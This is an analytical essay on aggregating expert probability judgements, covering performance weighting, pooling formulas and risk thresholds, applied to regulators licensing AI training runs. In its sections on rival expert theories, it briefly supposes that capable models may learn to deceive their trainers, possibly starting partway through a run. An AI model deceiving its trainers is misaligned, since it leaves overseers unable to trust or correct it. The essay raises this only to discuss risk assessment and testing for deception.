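In 2008, Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights across 45 panels that companies and public bodies had commissioned on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. They tested the performance weights on the same questions used to set them. They acknowledged that no theorem favours performance weights, so the case for them has to rest on experience. In the same year, Robert Clemen asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions, and others went on to test this. The table below compares the pools by combined score. The last two tests in the table, from Colson and Cooke and from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), use only studies carried out since 2006.

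| Test | Studies | Seeds held back | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens, 2008 | 45 | None | 44 |
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | One at a time | 9 |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13, each tested twice | Half | 20 of 26 tests |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 | One at a time | Significantly better overall |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Every possible division | 45 |
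| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | About 20% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 | About 20% | 42 |

Clemen's result was inconclusive, since luck alone would put performance weights ahead in nine or more of 14 studies about a fifth of the time. Cooke replied that holding back one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights depend on how well each expert's forecast fits the tosses, both experts get the same weight and the pool gives tails 50%. If one tail is held back, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives tails only 32%. The pool is then scored on that tail. Holding back a head likewise lowers the pool's chance of heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses, the pool's likelihood falls by a factor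 of (0.5/0.32)^10, or almost 90.

But the example depends on an exactly even record. If the record comes from tossing a fair coin, nine tosses don't help predict the tenth, and the pool gives the tenth result a 50% chance on average, as equal weights do. Cooke also complained that removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score threefold. That is true, but the complaint applies at least as much to the later tests, which remove more questions.

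Lin and Cheng's two analyses gave conflicting results. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures for individual studies differ greatly from those of the standard software, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against it. Eggstaff and colleagues' program contained some errors, which its users corrected after publication. Eggstaff and colleagues' test was much more thorough, with 1,022 divisions for a study with ten seeds, but it included divisions in which the weights were based on a single question. They also split the largest studies into parts that shared the same experts, so the 62 studies were not independent. Colson and Cooke removed the split studies and the duplicates, added 33 studies of their own, and found that performance weights won in 54 of the resulting 73.

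For their main result, Colson and Cooke held back about a fifth of the seeds because, they argued, the weights are then fairly stable and close to those the original study used. This choice also favoured performance weights, which won in 26 of 33 studies, tied for the most wins among the nine holdout sizes tried. Averaging over all nine sizes gives 23 wins. Chance would rarely produce either number, so performance weights still appear to have an advantage, though the choice of size exaggerates it. The advantage is much smaller than when no seeds are held back. Holding seeds back reduced the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score from 3.36 to 1.44, with a range of 0.44 to about 7.5 across individual studies.

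Cooke and colleagues found a typical ratio of 1.63. On this score, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins would be about one in five million.

### What the winning score rewards

In Colson and Cooke's test, performance weights had about 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weights but twice the information. The product of these ratios, 1.5, is close to the combined score ratio of 1.44. Performance weights therefore scored higher overall because their narrower distributions more than made up for a worse fit to the true values.

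In the test of 49 studies, mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss modest relative to the gain in information, because doubling the information roughly halves the width of the 90% range. They point out that a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5, and conclude that the Classical Model raises information "without sacrificing statistical accuracy".

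A perfect assessor averages 0.5 on long tests but 0.56 on tests with two questions. Equal weights come close to that at 0.54, while performance weights fall well short at 0.43. If every test had two questions and a pool's only fault were that its ranges are too narrow, a mean score of 0.54 would roughly correspond to 90% ranges that miss the true value about 12% of the time, and 0.43 to ranges that miss it about 26% of the time. The real difference may be smaller, because a pool also loses points if its medians are consistently too high or too low. Even so, the gap between the scores is too large for a regulator to ignore.

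Some evidence for performance weights does not depend on the combined score. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back questions. Those predictions reuse the same few hundred seed questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but they clearly favor performance weights. Cooke and colleagues measured the size of the errors. Relative to a simple average of the experts' medians, they report improvements of 65% for performance weights and 46% for equal weights when the analyst pools whole distributions. The typical error was therefore only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights, and this comparison held no questions back.

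### Shuffling the experts' answers

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. A low score might instead reflect an off day or an unlucky set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this without dividing the seed questions. If the differences between experts are only luck, it should not matter which expert gave which answer. For each seed question, they therefore randomly reassigned the panel's answers to a set of artificial experts. They then scored these experts and repeated the process 1,000 times for each study.

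In the earlier example, Expert A had counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 in the four intervals and scored 0.55, while Expert B had counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 and scored 0.0018. Shuffling their answers might produce one artificial expert with counts of 1, 4, 3 and 2 and another with 2, 3, 4 and 1, both scoring 0.31. If real panels consistently show a wider gap between their highest and lowest scores than shuffled panels do, the gap reflects differences between the experts rather than chance.

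In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. We would expect two or three such studies by chance. The researchers tried eight measures, including the best, worst and average scores, and chance did not explain the results on any of them. The very low scores were harder to explain by chance than the very high ones, so seed questions may be more useful for identifying poor assessors than for picking out the best one.

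Cooke and colleagues estimate that differences between experts might be pure luck in about a fifth of the 49 panels. They base this on the sum of the panels' p-values, which is 10.64. But a p-value is not the probability that luck explains the differences. P-values average 0.5 in panels where luck does explain them, so the same sum is compatible with luck in as many as 21 panels, or over two-fifths. A regulator would not know in advance whether the differences between its own experts were luck.

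They also mistakenly argue that real differences between experts mean equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. Experts can differ reliably even when ten questions are too few to show who is best, and averaging can cancel out errors that would remain if a single good expert were used. In their own data, equal weights have the higher mean statistical accuracy.

### The critics and the independent tests

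In the best-known exchange, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring much benefit. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that opponents of weighting consider stable differences between experts too difficult to measure. Cooke replied to Bolger and Rowe in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. His article, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the question.

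The shuffling test has since weakened one part of their case by showing that experts' scores on seed questions differ by more than chance would explain. They also questioned whether such scores measure knowledge of the subject at all. The public data can't resolve this, because they consist almost entirely of seed questions. If an expert's advantage disappeared when the questions changed, cross-validation on similar seeds would not reveal it. Cooke and Goossens themselves wrote in 2008 that such a finding would "cast a long shadow" over performance weights.

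Other contributors to the exchange disagreed about what a pool is for. Robert Winkler thought that information usually matters more than calibration, which would make the trade described above a good one. Granger Morgan worried that combining experts hides the views of outliers. Hanea and colleagues reply that a record of past performance helps show which outliers are worth listening to. That is a good reason to score experts, but a regulator can use the scores for this without turning them into weights.

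Cooke invented the Classical Model and is an author of both the 2017 and the 2020 evaluations, which judge it by the same score that sets its weights. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it is less of a concern because Cooke has published the data. Critics have used the data to run their own tests, and anyone can recompute the results with a different score.

The benefit also depends heavily on having one very good expert. In the test of 49 studies, the typical ratio of combined scores was 2.0 when the best expert received all the weight and 1.4 otherwise. In the earlier test of 33 studies, the ratio was only 1.14 when even the best expert had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Adding experts or seeds made no clear difference.

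The choice of seeds can also change which expert scores best. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They held back three seeds in each of the 560 possible ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these divisions, and seven of them received no weight in some divisions and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results validate the method in general rather than any particular set of weights, but a licence would depend on a particular set. If a regulator refused a run because of such a study, the company's lawyers could drop three seeds and possibly get a different expert's answer.

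Smaller studies by other teams have found less benefit. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, divided 58 experts into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Performance weights raised the median combined score from 0.41 to 0.50 or 0.60, depending on the version, but almost all of the gain came from narrower distributions. No version raised the groups' median statistical accuracy above the 0.36 achieved with equal weights, even though each was tested on the same questions used to set the weights, which should have favoured it. In some groups, performance weights made the pool's best estimates less accurate than those of a middling member. Hemming and colleagues conclude that nobody can count on an improvement in advance.

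The test by Hanea and colleagues is closer to a licensing question because it used yes-or-no events. The data come from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, with questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Hanea and colleagues had enough answers to calculate Classical Model weights for one group, whose members had done well the year before. The weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, and this test, too, scored the weights on the same questions used to calculate them. Across the tournament, participants who gave narrower ranges were not noticeably more accurate, so a regulator shouldn't treat a narrow range as a sign of knowledge.

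Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, tested an alternative that needs no seed questions. Their Bayesian method treats the experts' answers as data about an underlying range of expert opinion. It can also group experts who reason alike, so that a large group doesn't dominate just because it has more members. They compared the methods on the 45 older studies using the log score, which rewards a distribution for putting a high density on the true value. From these data, they estimated a 99.9% probability that their method has a better average score than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it has a better average score than the Classical Model.

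These results moderately favor performance weights. The Bayesian method clearly beat equal weights but only narrowly beat the Classical Model, which suggests that the Classical Model would also beat equal weights on a score its inventor did not design. But the Bayesian method did about as well without any seed questions. Wilson and colleagues also have a stake in their method, and they have not yet tried it in a new study from start to finish.

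### Narrower ranges and the upper tail

For many decisions, a range half as wide is worth some loss of accuracy. An engineer choosing the size of a pump loses money if the estimate is too high or too low, and a very wide range gives little guidance. A licensing rule is more sensitive to one end of the range. Suppose the panel estimates how capable a model will be, and the regulator approves the run if the chance of exceeding a dangerous level is at most 5%. If misses are divided evenly between the two ends, the rough conversion above puts the true chance of exceeding the pool's 95th percentile at about 6% with equal weights and about 13% with performance weights, which is more than twice the risk the regulator intended to accept.

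Equal weights can also delay safe projects. If the equally weighted pool's median is 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and its 95th percentile is 65%, a regulator with a danger level of 60% refuses the run. Performance weights that halve the range bring the 95th percentile down to 52.5%, and the regulator approves it. If the true result turns out to be 45%, the refusal under equal weights was unnecessary. But some unnecessary delays are worth accepting if the alternative is a substantial chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Hemming and colleagues also warn that the Classical Model's score is not designed mainly to avoid surprises outside the 90% range, and may give odd results when avoiding them is the priority, as it clearly is for a licence.

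The trade-off is even less attractive when the target is a single event. Each expert then gives one probability, and the pool is also one probability, so performance weights can't provide a narrower range, which was their main benefit in 49 studies. They only change how much each expert's probability counts. Asking for a frequency instead would restore a range, but Wilson and colleagues caution that many one-off events have no suitable set of similar cases, real or imagined. For such events, they ask directly for a probability.

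None of the large tests shows that performance weights would help with questions about a catastrophe. In all of them, experts estimated percentiles of measurable quantities, and weights based on one set of seed questions were tested on other seed questions from the same study. A catastrophe differs from the subjects of the seed questions far more than those subjects differ from one another. The closest evidence is a small, statistically insignificant gain in the geopolitical tournament, on events that resolved within about a year.

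Equal weights are therefore the better default for a licence. Cooke and Goossens, who invented the Classical Model, tell clients who prefer equal weights that there is "no scientific objection" as long as the pool's statistical accuracy is acceptable. A regulator could write that condition into its rule by keeping equal weights unless the equal-weight pool scores 0.05 or less for statistical accuracy on the seed questions. The pool scored that low in seven of the 45 older studies, but in only one of the 33 that Colson and Cooke examined.

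## Combining small probabilities that disagree

Even if the regulator gives every expert the same weight, it still has to choose a formula for combining their answers. The linear pool is one of several common formulas, and their results can differ tenfold when the answers range from one in 10,000 to nearly one in three. An American panel on pipe breaks in nuclear reactors faced the same problem.

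### One panel, seven results

For a single event, the simplest formulas are the arithmetic mean, which is the linear pool with equal weights, and the median. Two others, given here for n equally weighted experts, multiply the answers:

- Geometric mean: multiply the probabilities and take the nth root.
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean O of the odds, and turn it back into a probability, P = O/(1 + O).

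The last formula is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log odds. With unequal weights, the formula raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight, then multiplies the results.

The plain geometric mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. On the invented panel, it gives a 0.68% chance of catastrophe and, when applied to the chances of no catastrophe, 91.96%, for a total of only 92.6%. Scaling the two up to total 100% makes the chance of catastrophe 0.74%, which is exactly the result of using the geometric mean of odds.

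| Formula | Pooled probability | Decision at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.22% | Refuse |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest and lowest answers | 2.03% | Refuse |
| Arithmetic mean with weights 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 1.62% | Approve |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest answer | 1.53% | Approve |
| Median | 1% | Approve |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% | Approve |
| Geometric mean | 0.68% | Approve |

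The second row follows *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), which proposes discarding the outermost forecasts before averaging. The trimmed average is so close to the limit that the regulator would approve the run if the fourth expert said 4.8% instead of 5%. The unequal weights in the third row could come from seed questions on which the middle expert did best and the two outermost experts failed.

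### Who can decide the result alone

With five equal weights and a 2% limit, any answer above 10% forces a refusal under the arithmetic mean, even if the other four answers are zero. This keeps a worried minority visible, but the highest answer then largely determines P. To approve the run, the regulator would have to cut the fifth expert's weight from 20% to below 1.7%, if the other four experts share the remaining weight equally.

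The geometric mean of odds gives similar power to the lowest answer. If four experts say 5% and the fifth says anything below about 0.046%, the pooled probability drops below 2%. If one expert says zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the others say. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) also notes this sensitivity to probabilities near zero.

That sensitivity is a serious defect in a licensing rule, because people are worst at stating very small probabilities. If the first expert on the invented panel said one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.74% to 0.07%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. The regulator could set a minimum answer, such as 0.001%, but then the choice of minimum would affect the result.

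The median resists both kinds of outlier because it does not depend on how extreme they are. It would stay at 1% even if the fourth and fifth experts both moved to 99%.

Sometimes ignoring an outlier is right. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, and one commenter replied with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about 1%, which is absurd. Another commenter gave an example with the same numbers in which the outlier shouldn't be ignored. Ten people are asked how likely you are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate a tiny chance from the length of the sequence, but the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The regulator can't tell from the probabilities alone which case it faces,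 so it also needs the experts' reasons.

### New evidence and separate routes

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts' answers are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a safety test comes back clean, and everyone agrees that this result is four times as likely if the run is safe as if it will end in catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, each expert should divide their odds of catastrophe by four. The regulator can either ask the experts to do this and then pool their new answers, or pool the old answers and divide the pooled odds by four.

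| | Experts update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.25% | 1.91% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.19% | 0.19% |

When new evidence arrives, a regulator can update each expert's probability by the same likelihood ratio and then pool the results, or pool first and then update. With the arithmetic mean, the order can determine whether the regulator approves or refuses the run. The geometric mean of odds gives the same probability in either order, a property called external Bayesianity.

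The property is less important than it looks. Updating the arithmetic mean after a clean result lowers every expert's probability and shifts weight towards the experts who thought that result more likely, whereas the geometric formula leaves the weights unchanged. If the experts hold competing theories, the regulator should want that shift, because a theory that predicted the evidence better deserves more trust.

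The geometric formula can also give separate routes to disaster probabilities that don't sum to the correct total. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows this with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%.

With small probabilities, the error can be much larger. Suppose one expert gives a 3.9% chance of catastrophe through loss of control and 0.1% through misuse, another gives the reverse, and both treat the routes as mutually exclusive. Each expert's total is 4%. If the regulator pools the totals, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds both give 4%. If it pools each route separately and adds the results, the arithmetic mean still gives 4%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1.3%. A company could then turn a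 refusal into an approval by persuading the regulator to pool the routes separately.

A commenter suggested rescaling the pooled probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The post's author answered that the probability of one event would then depend on which other questions the regulator had asked. This objection is especially strong for a rule meant to be fixed in advance.

### Why an average of calibrated experts is not calibrated

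The arithmetic mean also has a well-known problem, which is that averaging calibrated forecasts generally produces forecasts that aren't calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, and so on for every other probability.

Suppose 20% of the training runs in some class are dangerous. Two experts each perform an independent test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the run is dangerous. An expert should put the probability that the run is dangerous at 50% after a warning and 5.9% after a clean result, and experts who do so are perfectly calibrated.

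| Test results | Average of the two experts | Actual chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Two warnings | 50% | 80% |
| One warning, one clean | 27.9% | 20% |
| Two clean | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Two clean test results are better evidence of safety than one, but averaging the experts' probabilities combines them as if both experts had run the same test. The average is too low when both tests indicate danger and too high when both are clean. In the second case, a regulator with a 2% limit would refuse runs that it should approve.

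Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that linearly combining well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, likewise showed that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts of an event's probability is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 1.

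These proofs assume experts who are better than most real ones. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011), which unifies and extends the earlier results, acknowledges that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. Hora also found that equally weighted averages of overconfident experts' judgments can be better calibrated than the experts themselves, because averaging widens ranges that were too narrow. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the panel grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that. Since most of the experts in Colson and Cooke's review had poor statistical accuracy, a licensing panel is more likely to be helped than harmed by the widening.

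### Pushing the pool towards the extremes

The usual correction for an underconfident pool is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. One method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The post *aggregating forecasts* gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the power that best fitted one set of forecasts. On the invented panel, the lower value would reduce the geometric mean of odds from 0.74% to 0.34%, and the higher value would reduce it to about one in 220 million, far below any panelist's estimate.

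The best evidence for extremizing comes from Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, though only some could be used on all three datasets. One dataset contained predictions about whether 25 published research findings would replicate, and the other two covered 155 and 304 geopolitical, economic and military events.

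The method that did best overall takes the arithmetic mean and pushes it away from 50% along an S-shaped curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The plain arithmetic mean was among the worst on at least two of four measures in every dataset, and the median was among the worst on at least one. Averaging log odds did moderately well. But the differences were small, with average Brier scores ranging across methods from 0.11 to 0.15 on the research findings and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the largest set of events.

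These results do not carry over to catastrophes. Between 19% and 52% of the events in the three datasets happened, and the researchers tuned the curve using the known outcomes. The curve they used for research findings would turn the invented panel's 7.22% into about one in 84,000, and would keep the pooled probability under a 2% limit until the experts' average exceeded 24%. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremizing does badly when the average is often on the wrong side of 50%. For a rare disaster, the average will almost always be below 50%, so extremizing will almost always make the run look safer, even when the run would cause the disaster.

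More fundamentally, 50% is the wrong starting point. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, find independent evidence, and end at 5%. Each expert's evidence raises the odds about fivefold, so together they imply a probability of 21.5%. If both had started at 20% and come down to 5%, the combined evidence would imply 1.1%. The correct pool of the same two answers can therefore be far above or far below the limit, depending on where the experts started.

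Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, analysed this idea for estimates of a quantity. They recommend averaging the estimates and then extremizing, which means moving the average away from the prior, the estimate everyone would have given before seeing any private evidence. They assume that each further expert adds less information than the last. Under that assumption, averaging the estimates of five experts guarantees at least 34% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information would achieve. Extremizing by the right factor raises the guarantee to 41%.

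For very large panels, the recommended factor approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73. On the invented panel, that factor would change 7.22% to 11.8% with a prior of 1%, but to 1.5% with a prior of 15%, and there is no agreed prior for an AI catastrophe. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no fixed factor suits every panel. If the experts all have the same information, it is best not to extremize at all, and AI specialists share many of their arguments. A licensing rule should therefore leave extremizing out.

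### Averaging percentiles

Sometimes the panel estimates a quantity, such as the share of dangerous tasks that a model will complete, and each expert gives a probability distribution for it. The analyst can average the probabilities, for example by taking the mean of the chances that the experts give to a result above 60%. Or the analyst can average the percentiles, taking the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, then of their medians, and so on.

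The second method, averaging the experts' percentiles, is easier, but it can completely hide a disagreement. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value.

Suppose a regulator approves a run if there is at most a 5% chance that the model completes more than 60% of the dangerous tasks. One expert's 5th and 95th percentiles for the share of tasks completed are 10% and 20%, and another's are 60% and 70%. Averaging the percentiles gives 35% and 45%, so the regulator approves the run. But the second expert sees a 95% chance that the model exceeds 60%. If the regulator instead averages the experts' probabilities of exceeding 60%, the result is at least 47.5%, and the regulator refuses the run.

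Averaging experts' percentiles and pooling their distributions also give different results on real panels. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Colson and Cooke report that averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies, compared with seven for the best single expert.

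Some people defend averaging percentiles because it gives narrower distributions than averaging probabilities and keeps their shape when all the experts' distributions have the same one. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) includes a theoretical example with three forecasters in which the expected squared error is 2.83. A calibrated pool would have an expected variance equal to that error, but averaging probabilities gives 4.17 and averaging percentiles gives 3.5. Both methods exaggerate the uncertainty in this example, averaging percentiles less so. Averaging percentiles is reasonable when forecasters are well calibrated and roughly agree, but a regulator worried about the upper tail should average probabilities.

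### Rival theories and noisy readings

If experts' estimates differ only because of error, like readings from five thermometers in the same tank, a sensible formula cancels the errors. When the errors are multiplicative, so that an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the median or the geometric mean of odds does this well, but the arithmetic mean would be far too high.

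Experts on AI risk may hold conflicting theories rather than make noisy measurements of the same quantity. One may think that training methods reliably produce obedient models, and another that sufficiently capable models will learn to deceive their trainers. If one of them is right, the truth doesn't lie halfway between their answers. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions under which each formula gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and each report gives the probability of the outcome in one case. Each report's weight is then the probability of its case. Multiplying odds is correct when the reports rest on independent evidence and share a prior of 50%, and any other prior requires a correction.

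Tammet and colleagues also show why simple accuracy tests can miss the difference. With two reports, averaging the probabilities, averaging the log odds and multiplying the odds always lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%, but often lead to different decisions at a threshold of 2%.

The debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised in 2023 suggests that much of the disagreement about AI comes from people holding different theories. If the differences had been mostly noise, eight weeks of shared evidence should have brought the two groups much closer together, but their medians ended at 20% and 0.12%. Weighting these equally gives 10% by the arithmetic mean and 1.7% by the geometric mean of odds, so the choice of formula would again determine whether the application is approved.

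On this reading, the invented panel's 7.22% is the risk according to someone who gives each expert a one-in-five chance of having the right theory, not an estimate of a hidden true rate. This makes the weights easier to argue about. An official who wants to approve the run has to explain why the fifth expert has less than a 1.7% chance of being right.

However, weighting experts equally can overweight a theory that several of them share. If three experts learned the same argument from the same teacher, that argument would count three times. A regulator could instead group the experts by theory, use the geometric mean of odds to cancel noise within each group, and average across the groups. If the first three members of the panel share one theory and the last two share another, the group estimates are 0.1% and 13.1%. Weighting the theories equally gives a P of 6.6%. The regulator would approve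 the run only if it gave the more worrying theory less than about a 15% chance of being right. The drawback is that someone has to sort the experts, preferably before seeing their estimates.

For a single licensing decision, the arithmetic mean is the best default. It suits cases where experts hold rival theories, its results can be added across separate routes to catastrophe, and it barely changes if an expert says one in a billion instead of one in 10,000. It also matches the way expected losses add up. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30% contributes 60,000 expected deaths, no matter how low the other four experts' estimates are.

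### When one number hides too much

A panel on which everyone says 7.22% has the same arithmetic mean as the invented panel, but the two may call for different decisions. Because the invented panel is divided, a test that could show which theory is right would be very valuable. If the fifth expert expects the model to start deceiving its trainers halfway through the run and the others do not, the regulator could allow training up to that point and then check for deception. This makes sense only if the danger before then is small, which the panel can also estimate.

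Such a test may be useful even when all five experts agree, since they may all be unsure which of the same two theories is right. The interviewer can find out by asking each expert what result would change their answer, and by how much.

An official who sees all the answers can also tell which ones a refusal depends on. On the invented panel, it depends only on the fifth expert's answer. If the answers were 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%, every formula in the table would give more than 2%, and the spread would matter much less.

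A rule that the regulator fixes in advance needs a formula for combining the experts' probabilities, because an official given only a range from 0.01% to 30% could justify either decision after the fact. The regulator should apply the formula it announced and publish every expert's answer and reasons. It can use the disagreements to choose which tests and conditions to attach to an approval.

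## Setting the threshold and the voting rule

The 2% limit has been an assumption so far, and it matters as much as the formula. With an 8% limit, the regulator would approve the invented panel's run even under the arithmetic mean. A regulator can justify a limit by weighing a run's benefits against the damage it might do, or by adopting a limit that society already accepts for another danger.

### Deriving a limit from costs

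Let B be the net benefit to society if the run goes well, and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe. On average, approving a run with a probability of catastrophe p gains (1 − p)B and loses pL, while refusing it gains and loses nothing. The regulator should therefore approve when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which is the same as:

p < B / (B + L)

If a catastrophe would kill a million people and the regulator values each life at $10 million, L is $10 trillion, and the limit for a run worth $200 billion is 1.96%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, L is $80,000 trillion and the limit is one in 400,000. When L is far larger than B, the limit is close to B/L, so a loss ten times as large makes the limit about ten times as strict.

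A target question about "at least a million deaths" covers extinction as well as smaller catastrophes, so L is the average loss over all the catastrophes that fit the definition. If one in 100 of them would kill everyone, L is about $810 trillion and the limit drops to one in 4,000. The limit depends heavily on how often such a catastrophe would lead to extinction, so the panel would have to estimate that too.

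Counting future generations lowers the limit much further. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, or 10 billion with Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 possible future people. That estimate would lower the limit in the example above to two in a trillion. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour. He also declines to rule out a one-in-a-million risk based on the 8,000 deaths alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads towards Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost.

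If a successful run would also remove a probability d of extinction from other causes, then B is roughly dL, and the limit is d/(1 + d), which doesn't shrink as L grows. If d is 2%, the limit is 1.96%. Häggström attributes an argument of this kind to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the greatest acceptable risk a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson instead defines it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it "might be as high as 0.02". Neither version justifies a 2% limit for a single run, because one model is unlikely to remove two percentage points of extinction risk, and a safer model a year later might remove as much.

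### Borrowing a limit from aircraft and reactors

Few regulators work out their limits this way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed other industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. Shipping regulators were an exception and used company revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the ratio to ships. For AI, revenues would exclude many benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

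The limits available for copying vary enormously:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at one in 10,000 a year, acceptable at one in a million |
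| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at one in a billion a year, acceptable at one in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear plants | 10 deaths; 100 deaths | One in 100,000 a year; one in 10 million a year |

For 1,000 deaths, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. The Dutch limit becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths, because the regulator wants to be especially cautious about large accidents. If extended to a million deaths, the Dutch limit would be one in a quadrillion a year, which no one could check.

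The choice of units also makes the aviation rule hard to apply. For a target question with a two-year horizon, or 17,520 hours, one in a billion per hour becomes about one in 57,000. But an airliner carries perhaps 200 people, so if the regulator wants the same expected deaths per hour from a disaster that kills a million, the limit over the same two years is one in 285 million. Both limits are faithful to the aviation rule in some sense, but the first is 5,000 times the second.

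The regulator also has to decide how many dangers one limit covers. The United States used to set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and now sets a combined limit of 100 in a million. A regulator that asks separately about loss of control and misuse should give each question only part of the total limit.

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed such comparisons with AI developers and officials. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the objections that frontier systems are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that general-purpose systems can cause harm in too many ways to list. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss limits.

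The reply is right about novelty, but reactors had another advantage. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most of the ways a system might fail, estimate the probability of each part's failure, and combine the results. No one has such a list for frontier AI. The borrowed limits still show how much risk people have accepted from other technologies, and a 2% threshold for a million deaths looks extremely lenient in comparison. But the limits don't provide a way to measure whether a training run meets them.

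### What has been proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues (2024) consider limits on risk better in principle than limits on capability, because risk limits concern the harm itself, but they found the available risk estimates too unreliable to decide anything alone. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the test results at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk estimate could also inform a decision directly. If it exceeded the limit, the company might have to carry out further tests or notify its board or the regulator, who could have a veto.

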